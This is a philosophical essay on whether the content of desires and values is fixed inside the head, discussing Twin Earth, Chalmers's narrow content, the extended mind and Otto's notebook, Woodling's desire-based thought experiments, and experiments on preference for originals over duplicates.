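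In *The Nature of Narrow Content*, Chalmers applies the same analysis to the man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The man uses the word "arthritis" *deferentially*, meaning he intends it to apply to whatever others in his community use it for. He should therefore give up his belief that arthritis can occur in thighs if he accepts that they use the word only for a disease of the joints, but keep it if he accepts that they use the word for a disease that can also occur in muscles. His duplicate should respond in the same way, so both men have roughly the concept of the disease that people around them call "arthritis".

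Internalists need a redescription like this for the two vegetarians. One objection is that each woman cares about what she eats, not about a word. Chalmers's view allows a reply, since he regards such descriptions as only rough summaries of the pattern of conclusions. A woman's conclusions about fish can depend on how people use a word even if the word isn't what she cares about.

Chalmers also sketches a positive argument that contents of this type are narrow. If a person can justify a thought by reasoning alone, so can a duplicate. The two can also consider the same scenarios, as long as the descriptions use only words whose meanings don't vary with the surroundings. So a scenario that supports the person's thought will also support the duplicate's matching thought. Sawyer and others doubt that there are enough such words to describe a whole world.

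In *Narrow Content* (2018), Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne raised a different problem with a character called Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. Each half contains a thought that he would express as "Kit is human". One thought is about a person to his left, and the other is about a wax figure to his right. The two thoughts match in every internal respect, so they must have the same narrow content, but only one is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers replied that content could depend on which particular thought it belongs to, and that this would still be "internalist enough to be interesting". But this view no longer implies the internalist's original claim that exact duplicates share all their contents.

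Gabriel Segal thinks the search for a second kind of content is unnecessary, because ordinary content is already narrow. He points out that people reason and act with concepts of things that don't exist, such as ghosts and phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Ghosts don't exist, so they can't help determine the content of a child's wish to see one. Since people would reason and act the same way whether or not the kind existed, Segal suspects that the surroundings don't determine the content even when the kind does exist. On his view, Oscar and his twin have the same concept, one that leaves open what sort of stuff it refers to. Like Crane, he thinks Burge's patient has a private concept.

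Noam Chomsky objects to the use of thought experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds a view similar to Robert Cummins's, that we need empirical research to learn about the nature of belief. If he is right, we would lose the main reason for saying that the twins want different things, though this wouldn't show that they want the same thing. Segal's position is the simplest form of internalism, and it fits the variation in people's intuitions about Twin Earth. It has more trouble explaining the patient who accepts his doctor's correction, and anyone who wants the ring to be real gold.

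### A table for "I want water"

We can lay out the dispute in a table, adapted from one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about a belief about the contents of a beaker. A man says "I want water" and then drinks a glass of H₂O. The rows give the environment we take to be his actual home, and the columns give the world where we judge his desire. If the lakes in that world hold XYZ, somebody has imported the H₂O. Each cell shows whether drinking H₂O satisfies his desire.

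| Environment taken as actual | Judged in a world where lakes hold H₂O | Judged in a world where lakes hold XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| Earth: lakes hold H₂O | Yes | Yes |
| Twin Earth: lakes hold XYZ | No | No |

The wide content of the desire is a row. Oscar's is the Earth row, so H₂O satisfies his desire wherever he drinks it, while his twin's is the Twin Earth row, so H₂O never satisfies his. Moving Oscar to Twin Earth overnight would change his column but not his row. If the externalist is right about slow switching, decades there could change his row too.

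The diagonal runs from the top left to the bottom right and reads "yes" then "no". Each entry shows whether the desire is satisfied in a world when that same world is taken as actual. H₂O satisfies the desire if and only if it is the liquid in the local lakes. Both twins' desires have this diagonal, which amounts to a desire for some of the local watery liquid.

In the notation of the hard-drive example, each cell is t(E)(E′), where E is the row and E′ is the column. Each row is t(E), the utility function u that we get by supplying an environment. The diagonal is t(E′)(E′), which is v, the internalist's fixed utility function. The whole table is the rule t. Fodor's narrow content is the same kind of rule, since it takes an environment and returns a row.

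Chalmers identifies the narrow content of beliefs with something equivalent to the diagonal, but he remarks in a note that this is not enough for desires in general. His example is "I wish I were two inches taller". Suppose the person wishing this is 65 inches tall. The row for her actual situation has "yes" in the worlds where she is 67 inches tall. On the diagonal, though, we judge each world by the height she has in it, so she would need to be two inches taller than she is in that same world. No world meets that condition, so the diagonal makes an ordinary wish impossible to satisfy. The narrow content of her wish therefore has to be the whole table, which is a problem for any internalist who hopes to replace t with v in every case.

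### Is the rule already a value?

If the twins share only t, the internalist may have shown less than it seems. If the twins were offered two sealed bottles, one of H₂O and one of XYZ, t alone wouldn't determine which bottle either man would be better off with, because it gives opposite answers for the two environments. This is the Lake Superior problem again, with satisfaction in place of truth. If the content of a value should determine what would fulfil it, t looks like only part of a value.

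The internalist can answer that t already settles many choices. If we offer Oscar a glass of water from his own well or a glass of gin, he prefers the water in both rows, and neither he nor we need to know any chemistry to tell. The rule gives a definite preference whenever it ranks the options the same way in every environment that might be his. It can also guide a choice when the rankings differ. If it is 90 per cent likely that Oscar comes from Earth, and a satisfied desire counts as 1 and an unsatisfied one as 0, the bottle of H₂O has an expected value of 0.9 for him and the XYZ has 0.1.

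But that calculation needs probabilities for the possible environments, and t doesn't supply them. When chemists tell Oscar that his lakes hold H₂O, he learns more about what he already wanted rather than acquiring a new desire, so it isn't quite right to call the rule a value with a gap that he has yet to fill. The rule seems to be everything Oscar contributes to the value, but we still need to know the environment to know what would fulfil it. Internalists could reasonably call that contribution the value, and externalists a part of it, but they would still agree that a person who knew t and not E couldn't choose between the bottles with confidence.

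### Words that have no Twin Earth

For some desires the rows are all the same, so the question doesn't arise. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, calls an expression *Twin-Earthable* if someone can use it non-deferentially while a twin's matching use picks out something different. A twin here is someone whose mind works the same way and who has the same conscious experiences. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but "zero" is not. The restriction to non-deferential uses is important because almost any word, even "zero", could mean different things in two communities if people let their community settle what they mean.

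Chalmers argues that Putnam's examples work for names and natural kind words, but don't extend to the core uses of words like "conscious", "friend", "cause", "two" and "and". There is no hidden substance behind "two" that could differ on another planet. If he is right, a woman who wants at least two friends, and who isn't relying on other people for the meanings of those words, wants the same thing as any twin of hers. In her case t(E) is the same utility function for every E, so we can tell what she values from t without knowing E.

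Pleasure and pain are the most important candidates, since many people care about them for their own sake. They aren't on Chalmers's list, but he generally assumes that how an experience feels depends only on what is inside the person. On that assumption, someone who wants a certain feeling to end wants the same thing as their twin, even if the twin's lakes contain a different liquid. Some externalists, including William Lycan and Michael Tye, reject the assumption and think that how an experience feels also depends on the environment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the worry that new thought experiments could show that even "painful" has wide content.

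Many values combine both sorts of word. "That no whale suffers" contains a word for a natural kind and a word for a felt state, so even if the suffering part is the same in every row, the whale part may not be. Values about number and fairness have the same limitation. Two people might agree exactly on what an equal share is while their surroundings determine what is being shared.

A thought experiment by Justin Fisher (2007) suggests that even the values that seem most clearly fixed from within may depend on the environment. He imagined a species, the pulselings, that evolved under pulses of cosmic rays arriving every hundredth of a second and whose brains need the pulses to work normally. Another species evolved without the pulses, and its brains work normally only in their absence. For a moment, a pulseling and a member of the other species could have physically identical brains while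 one was driving down a road and the other was playing a saxophone. Their thoughts would plausibly be entirely different too.

Chalmers grants the point about physical duplicates and proposes that internalists revise their claim to say that what is in the mind depends on a person's internal state together with their *local dispositions*, the ways that one internal state tends to lead to the next. The pulses matter because they change these dispositions, while the chemistry of a distant lake doesn't. This revision keeps most of what internalists wanted, but it changes the answer to the brain-scan question, because a record of every particle in a brain at one instant might not be enough to tell us what its owner wants. We would also need to know how the brain runs from one moment to the next, and about anything nearby that it needs to run that way.

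## The case that some values are stored outside the head

Although Chalmers defends narrow content, he and Clark argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a person's beliefs can consist partly of things in the person's surroundings. This claim concerns the *carrier* of a mental state, the physical thing that holds it, as paper and ink hold a story. Content externalists can agree that the carrier of every value is in the brain. If some values have carriers partly outside the brain, a brain scan would miss them for a simpler reason, because part of each one would be somewhere else.

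### Otto's notebook

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, and he writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as a memory does for her.

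Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The two men believe different things and, unlike Oscar and his twin, also act differently, so Fodor's doubt about whether wide content explains behaviour doesn't arise. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark describes Otto's case as closer to narrow content that has spread beyond the body than to wide content. So someone could hold that everything Otto thinks depends only on what is inside Otto, as long as "Otto" includes the notebook, and still answer "no" to the brain-scan question.

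The most common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about 53rd Street only when he looks there. Clark replies that we could also describe Inga as believing only that the address is in her memory. We don't, because she uses her memory without having any beliefs about it. Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it just as unthinkingly.

Not every record counts. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

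1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. Clark later used only the other three, which he thought rule out a book in his home library and Google on a phone.

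The notebook holds a belief, while Otto's desire to see the exhibition is in his head. Clark and Chalmers come closest to discussing a value when they describe a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals, which they say we might even call a case of "extended desire". To adapt the Otto example, suppose his notebook also records that he gives a tenth of his pension to the lifeboat service because he cares that nobody drowns off the coast where he grew up. He forgets this every month, reads the entry, and gladly sends the money. By the reasoning Clark and Chalmers apply to his belief, he still cared about this while he had forgotten it.

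Otto only has to read an address to use it, but a value also has to motivate him. If he read the lifeboat entry and felt no inclination to pay, we would say he used to care. If the entry does motivate him, part of the value is his brain's readiness to respond to entries like that one. At most, then, the value is stored in the notebook and the brain together.

### Is the notebook part of Otto or just useful to him?

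In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, inferring that something is part of a person's mind from its close interaction with the person. They open the paper with a joke about this mistake, in which a pencil thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is using it. Similarly, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract interact closely with the muscle but are not part of it.

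Clark answered in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, though it is part of a system that does. The argument depends on whether the notebook belongs to such a system, and the conditions are meant to distinguish parts of the system from tools it uses. This seems a good answer to the charge of fallacy, because Clark and Chalmers argued from the role the entry plays, not from closeness alone.

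Philosophers disagree about whether playing the role of a mental state is enough to count as one. Adams and Aizawa think that mental processes must involve content that does not come from convention. Ink marks mean something only because people have agreed on how to use them, whereas the meaning of Inga's brain states doesn't depend on any agreement. They also think that brains process information by different principles from notebooks and other tools. Human memory, for example, tends to retain the first and last items of a list, and they doubt that any laws cover people together with all the things they use as reminders. They accept that a mind could extend into the world, but think that human minds don't.

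Clark answers the point about convention by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them when needed. We would surely count this store as part of their memory, even though the words get their meaning from convention. He also suspects that processes inside the brain differ from one another as much as they differ from processes that use a notebook.

Even if Clark is right, the meaning of a notebook entry such as "be a vegetarian" depends on how people nearby use the word. Matching notebooks in the two countries that use "vegetarian" differently would record different values, so someone who had read both the brain and the notebook would still need to know how the word is used in that country to know what the person values.

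Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, objects that the notebook affects Otto's behaviour only by affecting what he consciously thinks when he reads it. If Twin Otto misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street. Gertler accepts that the notebook has the same status as stored memories, but concludes that neither is strictly part of the mind, which consists only of what a person is thinking and feeling at the time. This conclusion is hard to accept for values, which are lasting by definition, because it would also place a sleeping parent's love for a child outside the parent's mind.

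Another worry is that the mind would spread without limit. If a notebook counts, it is hard to see why a library or the internet shouldn't. Philosophers call this problem *cognitive bloat*, and *Superdupersizing the Mind* argues that it persists. Clark and Chalmers rely on their conditions to prevent it, and accept that some borderline cases have no definite answer. But the conditions may exclude some ordinary memories, which people acquire without consciously accepting anything and sometimes fail to consult. Some critics therefore argue that the moderate position is unstable. If the role alone matters, far more than Otto's notebook will count, and requirements strict enough to keep the mind small may exclude the notebook too.

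### Vows, scriptures and institutions

People keep some of their most important commitments in writing. Suppose Agnes joined a religious order at twenty and signed a vow to own nothing. She consciously accepted the vow, and the words are on the paper because she did, so the written vow easily passes the fourth condition. It probably fails the first, because people who take a vow seriously tend to remember it rather than look it up. If the paper lies in an archive while Agnes lives by what she remembers, burning it would not change what she values. The paper would be more like Otto's notebook if the vow had forty clauses and she looked up the relevant one before each decision.

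The third condition is also a problem, because people often make vows to bind themselves at times when they will want something else. Agnes may then read the clause and obey it reluctantly, which makes the paper look more like a rule imposed on her than a record of what she cares about. But people also struggle to live up to values that are entirely in their heads.

A religious text can meet the first three conditions. A believer might carry a book of religious law everywhere, look up what to eat and how to mourn, and accept whatever she finds. If she has to weigh rival interpretations, the book no longer meets the third condition, and perhaps not the second. But the fourth condition is the main difficulty, because she didn't write the book and may have accepted it as a whole without reading most of it.

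Gertler's example of Elsa shows what happens if accepting something as a whole is enough. Elsa mistakes a demon for a virtuous being and gives it complete control over her beliefs. The demon never sleeps, its influence reaches her directly, she can't help accepting the beliefs it gives her, and she agreed to the arrangement. All four conditions seem to hold, yet it is very odd to call the demon part of Elsa's mind. Requiring acceptance of each item avoids this result, but then only the passages that the believer has read and accepted can be part of her values.

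Institutions are weaker candidates for storing a person's values. Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one person's beliefs couldn't be partly in another person's head, as in an unusually interdependent couple, if there is a high degree of trust, reliance and access. Few people have this relationship with a parliament or a synod. Its members argue, its rulings take years, and most people who live under those rulings did not choose the members.

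If a value is stored outside the head, it may also be unclear whose value it is. Gertler imagines that Otto shares a notebook with his twin, Ingo, and that each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. The entry for the museum would then be the same belief in two minds, and Otto would have no special access to it. If a whole community relied on a register of rules in this way, a clerk who altered one line could change what thousands of people valued without their knowing. A defender could reply that a secretly altered line fails the fourth condition, but so would a rule that officials properly adopted without consulting the members.

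### "Whatever my tradition teaches"

Many people are better described as *deferring* to a tradition. Suppose Joan cares about living by her church's teaching. The church forbids cremation, but she has never heard of the rule or thought about the subject. Her brain holds only a pointer to the church's teaching, not the rule itself. She relies on her church to say what she should care about, much as Putnam relied on experts to say which trees are elms.

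Clark's reply about Inga's memory doesn't apply to Joan, because Otto uses his notebook without thinking about it, while Joan thinks about her church and has reasons for following it. So it is accurate to say that she wants to do whatever the church teaches, and then finds out what that is.

If this is all she values, then her value is entirely in her head, and the church's rules only determine what would satisfy it, just as the count determines which candidate the citizen wants in office. If the church's leaders permit cremation next year, her value stays the same, but being cremated no longer goes against it. This corresponds to v, which judges each world by the teaching found in that world. Awkwardly, bribing the leaders to permit everything would then make Joan's value very easy to satisfy.

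Alternatively, we might say that Joan has the tradition's own values, including one against cremation. The effect of a change in teaching then depends on how she came to have them. If the church's rulebook is a carrier, like Otto's notebook, a new edition changes her values, possibly before she hears about it. But if the teaching she grew up with fixed the content of her values, as the local liquid fixes the content of "water", she still values what the old edition required. The leaders have then abandoned something she cares about, even if she goes along with them. This second case corresponds to t(E), with the old teaching as part of E.

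When churches have changed their doctrine, some believers have accepted the new teaching and others have broken away in the name of the tradition, which suggests that believers differ in what they value. Someone who would stop minding cremation on the day of the announcement doesn't seem to have cared about it for its own sake. She seems to have valued only following the church. Few people defer so completely, though. After years of attending burials, Joan might come to care about burial itself, and that value would be in her brain. She might also follow the church because she thinks its leaders know what is right, and then she would want to know whether they had corrected a mistake or given in to pressure.

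Clark and Chalmers note that their view can disagree with Burge's about deference. Suppose the man with the pain in his thigh always acts on what his doctor says about his illness. The doctor's belief might then count as partly his, which would give him the true belief that he has some other disease in his thigh. On Burge's account, he falsely believes that he has arthritis there. Clark and Chalmers allow that the two views might agree if the man consulted doctors only about the meanings of words.

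### AI assistants as carriers

Clark has since applied the extended mind to generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that stop people's own thinking from degrading when they hand some of it over to AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that the original conditions conflict with good practice. Teams of people and AI go wrong mainly when people automatically accept what the AI produces, so someone who uses a language model well checks its answers. The model then fails the third condition, and the person is only consulting it. The paper prefers the looser notion of an "AI extender", which does not require automatic acceptance, and warns that people who rely on one may lose the ability it extends or become open to manipulation through it.

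*AI as IA* (2025) comes closest to the question about values. It describes Theodore, who has a moral adviser on his phone and always accepts its advice without hesitation. One could then argue that the adviser's ethical reasoning is authentically Theodore's own. But the adviser produces new judgements, whereas Otto's notebook returns what Otto put there, so Theodore's position is closer to Elsa's. Suppose the company that runs the adviser replaces the model overnight. If the adviser is part of his mind, Theodore wakes up with different values. If he is deferring to it, he still values following its advice, and only the advice has changed. The second description seems much more natural, and it makes it easier to say what has gone wrong if the new advice is terrible.

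Some later defenders of the extended mind no longer require an outside resource to do what a brain could do. As *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains, they think a tool can qualify by complementing the brain, so that the process would not be the same without it. An AI adviser would qualify more easily on this view, but so would many other things, which makes it harder to avoid bloat, where too much counts as part of the mind.

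For some practical purposes, it may not matter where the mind ends. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting a system someone is actively reasoning with needs a justification proportional to what the person loses, even if the system is only scaffolding. Similarly, destroying Otto's notebook would stop him from supporting the lifeboats, whether or not the notebook is part of him.

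### Goals elsewhere in the body

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that AI alignment should take account of goals that the body has but the brain does not represent. For example, some mechanisms in the body keep temperature and blood sugar within certain ranges, and others suppress cancers that the person never knows about. Miller reasoned that if a thermostat can have a goal without being conscious, so can these mechanisms. An AI system couldn't learn such goals by asking people, so it would have to learn them from evolutionary biology and medicine, and perhaps from sensors on or in the body.

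Miller was unsure whether bodies literally have values. When he polled his Twitter followers, 35 per cent of about 1,550 respondents said that bodies literally have unconscious values and preferences, and 40 per cent said they don't. He warned against taking the poll seriously as data.

One objection is that an organ's function is not a value, since a heart has the function of pumping blood whether or not anyone cares about it. A commenter on Miller's essay argued that what happens in the body matters because it affects the person's experience. Bodily functions can also conflict with what people value. Bodies evolved to reproduce, but a woman who doesn't want children isn't failing to get something she values. Miller himself thought that an AI might rightly favor the brain over the body when a dying patient refuses treatment or a firefighter risks death to save others. If so, which functions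 count must depend on something other than the functions themselves.

The set point for blood sugar also has little in common with Otto's notebook. People don't consult it or accept information from it, and most have never heard of it. Miller's examples do show that someone who wants to stay healthy may not know what that requires, and that much of the answer is in the body. But those facts about the body only determine what would satisfy the value, as the count does for the citizen.

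His hardest case is a girl with anorexia who says she shouldn't eat today, although her heart may soon fail if she doesn't. Most people would want an AI assistant to do more than follow her stated wishes. We can explain this without attributing values to her heart, because eating is in her interest, and a person's interests can differ from their values.

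## Whether the arguments about belief carry over to desire

The classic externalist thought experiments are about beliefs. Externalists usually extend the conclusion to desires because people use the same concepts in wanting as in believing. Woodling (2016), in *Externalist Thought Experiments and Directions of Fit*, reruns the experiments with desires in place of beliefs and argues that they then support internalism.

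The title refers to a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers usually credit to Elizabeth Anscombe. If Ilse believes that the river runs clean and it doesn't, her belief is at fault and she should change it. If she wants the river to run clean and it doesn't, there may be nothing wrong with her desire, and the river has to change. Philosophers say that beliefs have a *mind-to-world direction of fit* and desires a *world-to-mind* one. Woodling thinks this difference affects how we judge the examples. With a belief, we are tempted to look first at how the world is, while with a desire we look first at how the person conceives of what they want.

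### The bottle and the thigh

In Woodling's first case, somebody moves a man and a bottle of Earth water to Twin Earth without the man's knowledge. He stays long enough for slow switching to take effect, so his word "water" now means what his neighbours mean by it. One day he says "I want a drink of water" and drinks from the bottle. On the externalist reading, the H₂O he drank did not satisfy his desire. He would still have to drink XYZ, which he can't tell from H₂O, to get what he wanted. Woodling finds this incredible. H₂O satisfied the man's desire for a drink on Earth, and it is hard to see why it would have stopped doing so.

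An externalist can try to avoid this verdict by saying that the traveller gains a new concept without losing the old one. His desire might then involve the old concept, in which case the bottle would satisfy it. Woodling replies that, on this account, we need to know a lot about a person's situation before we can say what they are thinking. The original Twin Earth story moves directly from the meaning of "water" to the content of each twin's belief, so it can't support externalism by itself.

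This reply seems weak. The twins in the original story have never travelled and each has met only one liquid, so each has only one concept that "water" could express. But the externalist's way of avoiding the problem is also doubtful. A man who has ordered drinks on Twin Earth for years would presumably use his new concept when he wants a drink, and then the bottle still wouldn't give him what he wants. The example doesn't need the journey. If someone had handed Oscar a glass of XYZ on Earth in 1750, it would have quenched his thirst, and we could ask whether he had got what he wanted.

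In the second case, Burge's patient says "I want the arthritis in my thigh to go away." In his community "arthritis" covers only the joints, so on the externalist reading he wants something impossible, because there was never any arthritis in his thigh to go away. His duplicate lives where the word also covers muscles, so on that reading, if both men's pain stops, only the duplicate gets what he wanted. Woodling accepts that people sometimes want the impossible, as when a child wants Santa to bring a pony, but the patient's pain is real and can stop. Woodling concludes that both men want the same thing, for the pain that feels to them like arthritis to stop.

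That description of their desire seems to leave too much out. If a drug removed the pain but let the disease keep destroying the muscle, the patient would hardly agree that he had got his wish. A better description is that he wants to be rid of whatever disease is causing the pain. He can want this without knowing the disease's name, so Woodling is still right that a mistaken medical label doesn't make the wish impossible to fulfil.

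Woodling concludes from the two cases only that the classic thought experiments can't support externalism by themselves. He doesn't claim to have shown that externalism is false, and he doesn't dispute Putnam's claim about words. "Water" can mean different things on the two planets even if the traveller's desire stays the same. In that case, the traveller misdescribes his desire when he reports it on Twin Earth.

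### Can externalists keep beliefs and give up desires?

An externalist could accept both cases and still hold that surroundings help determine the content of beliefs but not of desires. Woodling answers that this would break the link between wanting and acting. The traveller goes to the kitchen because he wants a drink of water and believes that water comes out of the tap. If "water" expresses one concept in the desire and another in the belief, the belief isn't about the thing he wants, and the two together can't explain why he went to the kitchen. The same problem arises for the patient, who makes an appointment because he wants to be rid of his arthritis and believes that a doctor can help with it.

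This answer seems right, but it can support either internalism or externalism. If beliefs and desires have to share their concepts, someone convinced by Woodling's cases has a reason to be an internalist about beliefs as well. Someone convinced by the original cases has an equally good reason to be an externalist about desires, and to accept an odd result about a bottle.

Woodling also considers the reply that his cases are too strange for people's reactions to count for much. He points out that Twin Earth is just as strange, so the reply would take away the externalists' evidence too. Some externalists, such as Fodor, hold that a concept gets its content from whatever normally causes people to use it. Woodling does not dispute their view here, because they don't base it on the classic thought experiments.

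### Two desires in place of one

The most interesting reply is that Woodling treats two desires as one in each case. The traveller wants to quench his thirst, which the bottle does, but he also wants what he calls "water", which the bottle doesn't contain. Likewise, the patient wants the pain to stop and also wants his arthritis to stop, and only the first desire is satisfied.

Woodling objects that this reply relies on a "wooden" view of which concepts people use. Sometimes a person thinks of water as a substance with a particular hidden structure, and sometimes just as a clear, drinkable liquid. Someone who is merely thirsty usually doesn't care about the structure, so we have no reason to think his desire depends on it. To support this, Woodling proposes telling the traveller everything about the two liquids and asking whether he still thinks he got what he wanted. Woodling expects him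 to say yes.

The test is meant to separate getting what one wants from merely believing that one has. Suppose a man sets out to buy his wife a diamond necklace and a dishonest jeweller sells him cubic zirconia. He believes he has got what he wanted, but he would change his mind as soon as he learned the truth. According to Woodling, learning the truth would not change the traveller's mind.

But a person can be content with an outcome that didn't satisfy their desire. Suppose Tom wants a taxi to the station and a neighbour offers him a lift. Tom is content, but he never got a taxi. His desire for one lapsed because it no longer had a point. The traveller's desire for water may have lapsed in the same way once his thirst was gone, so his being content doesn't show that the desire was satisfied. The two-desires reply is therefore stronger than Woodling allows.

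The second desire is easy to see in another version of the arthritis case. Suppose the patient's mother had severe arthritis in her hands, and he has left money in his will to help find a cure. When the doctor corrects him about his thigh, he will want treatment for whatever is wrong with it, but he will presumably still want the money to go to research on the joint disease. His duplicate's money would go to research on the broader group of ailments. So the concept of arthritis shapes some of the patient's desires, even if it doesn't shape his wish for relief.

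Grant and Phillips-Brown offer a third way to describe the traveller. If they are right that spoiled milk doesn't satisfy Millie's desire to drink milk, then an externalist who has settled which liquid counts as "water" hasn't yet settled what would satisfy someone who "wants water". But their point is about outcomes that match the words and still don't satisfy the desire, whereas the traveller's bottle would have to satisfy his desire without matching the words.

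The two-desires reply helps externalists about values less than it first seems to. The traveller wants water in order to quench his thirst, as Tom wants a taxi in order to reach the station. If we split the traveller's desire in two, the desire with wide content is only for a means, so it isn't a value. The other desire, to stop feeling thirsty, is for something he wants for its own sake, but his twin could share it.

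### Wanting a thing for what it does

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between wanting something for its effects and wanting a particular kind of thing or a particular individual. The traveller wants water for what it does, so a substitute with the same effects is as good. The man buying a necklace wants diamonds, and even the best imitation can leave him without what he wanted.

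We can tell these apart with Woodling's test, in which we offer someone a perfect substitute and tell them the whole truth about it. The answer depends on the person as well as the object. Suppose two men both say "I want a diamond necklace." One wants diamonds because they impress his in-laws, and would be delighted with an imitation that no jeweller could detect, while the other wants real diamonds and would feel cheated.

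The second man's desire becomes a Twin Earth case if nobody yet knows what diamonds are made of and the mines on Twin Earth yield a different crystal, equally hard and bright. The man and his twin both want the real thing. If the man got a necklace of the Twin Earth crystal and later learned how the two crystals differ, he might well say that it wasn't diamond. His twin would say the same of a necklace made from our diamonds. By Woodling's own test, two men who are internally alike would then have desires that different necklaces satisfy.

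Woodling holds that "factors about our interest in the world", not the environment, decide which concept a person uses. Those factors seem to decide whether the hidden structure matters to someone. But once it matters, what is in the mines determines which structure it is. His two cases don't show this because they are about thirst and pain, desires for which a person's surroundings seem least likely to matter. Someone who cares about a species of tree, or about keeping a religious law, is more like the man who wants real diamonds.

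### A child and her duplicate

The desire for diamonds still leaves some room for doubt, since one diamond is as good as another and not everyone cares about crystals. Love for one's own child leaves much less. Suppose Maria's daughter, Lena, is out sailing in a storm. On Twin Earth, Twin Maria is identical to Maria on the inside, and her daughter, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Lena, is out in a matching storm. One girl comes home and the other drowns. Only one mother's strongest desire is satisfied, though the two women's brains were identical until then.

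Now suppose it was Lena who drowned, and someone offers Maria the other girl, truthfully explaining that she is an exact duplicate. Maria might come to love the girl, but she wouldn't think her wish for Lena to come home had been granted. Maria herself insists on the difference. The example also doesn't depend on hidden chemistry, experts, or anyone misunderstanding a word.

An internalist can still say that the two mothers want the same thing, each relative to herself. Both want "my daughter" to be safe, much as Alfred could have had the same belief about a different apple. It is very hard to deny that the mothers' desires have different satisfaction conditions, but quite easy to deny that they also differ in content. With "water", a difference in content is harder to deny, because Burge gave good reasons for thinking that the word doesn't work like "my". But a difference in satisfaction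 conditions is easier to deny, because thirsty people don't seem to mind which liquid they get.

It is unclear, however, what "my daughter" should mean in this description. Suppose kidnappers took Lena when she was five and left a duplicate in her place, and Maria brought the duplicate up for ten years without suspecting anything. If she found out, she would surely want to find Lena and would still love the girl at home. Neither "the girl I gave birth to" nor "the girl I brought up for ten years" covers both girls. An internalist like Chalmers can answer that no short description has to capture Maria's love, as long as her state of mind settles how she should respond to each possible story about her past. This is a fair answer, but it means that we can't work out which girls she loves from her state of mind unless we also know what really happened.

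When someone wants food in their own stomach, we only need to know whose desire it is to know which stomach has to be full. With Maria, we also have to find out which children she has met and cared for. A rescuer with only a scan of Maria's brain could learn everything about how Lena looks and talks, but could not tell Lena, the girl Maria loves, from a duplicate in the next boat.

### What people refuse to exchange

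Psychologists have used toys to test something similar to offering a parent a duplicate child. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, convinced young children that a machine could copy any object. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and a hidden accomplice slipped a replica into it. The study involved 43 children aged between three and six. Glenn (2010), in *Significant Objects Meme (18)*, quotes an account by the journalist Jonah Lehrer, in which children who saw the machine copy an ordinary toy chose the copy 62 per cent of the time.

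Twenty-two of the children had brought a blanket or soft toy to which they were strongly attached. Four refused to let it go into the machine. Of the 18 who agreed, 13 would not take the copy, according to Women's Health Today's *the comfort of childhood toys and attachment* (2017). So 17 of the 22 wouldn't accept a substitute, though the sample is small.

The children's readiness to take copies of other toys counts against the idea that they just didn't trust the machine to make a good copy. So does the second study, in which children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than its copy, but showed no such preference with another kind of valuable object. The Psychologist reports that the children thought copies of silver objects were physically equivalent to the originals, so they apparently valued the Queen's cup or spoon for its history.

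The results are good evidence that children care about particular objects from an early age, and not just about how those objects look and feel. This makes it harder to redescribe a child's wish for her blanket as a wish for anything with the right texture and smell. But the results aren't direct evidence for externalism, because no experiment can compare two children with identical brains. An internalist could say that two such children would both want "the blanket I have always slept with".

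We should also be careful about extending the result from toys to people. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed children of five and six a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. The children thought that the second hamster shared more of the first one's physical properties than of its memories. So someone who refuses a duplicate of a loved one may be assuming that the duplicate lacks something, such as memories of their life together. To show that the refusal comes from attachment to the individual, we would have to find people who still refused when they fully believed that nothing was missing.

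Adults value originals too. *Art and authenticity*, which reports five experiments with imaginary duplicates, traces the extra value of original art to people's views of the artist's performance in making it and to the artist's physical contact with it. The performance and the contact are facts about the object's past, and even a full examination of the object and its owner's brain might not reveal them.

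The strength of such preferences varies. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* reports a study in which 609 adults in the United States and India estimated the monetary value of various objects and their duplicates, with the value of every original set at $10,000. The importance of being the original differed between the countries for a painting and for a sweater that had belonged to the respondent's favourite celebrity. So people who treasure a painting may not all treasure it in the same way. Prices also aren't a good measure of what people care about for its own sake, since someone who would happily hang a copy may still know that it would sell for less.

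The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked a similar question in 2010 about a person's whole life. He had students imagine learning that all their experiences had come from a computer simulation, and that they could now either stay connected or leave for their real lives. 87 per cent chose to stay when told that they were really prisoners, 46 per cent when told nothing about their real lives, and half when told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

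If people cared only about contact with reality, the prison should not have put so many of them off. Half would also turn down Monaco, which is a little surprising if they care only about how life feels. De Brigard's explanation was that people prefer what they are used to. The answers also fit attachment to particulars, because someone who has spent a lifetime in a simulation has made all their friends there and would lose them by leaving. We can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right, and people may be poor judges of what they would do in a situation this strange.

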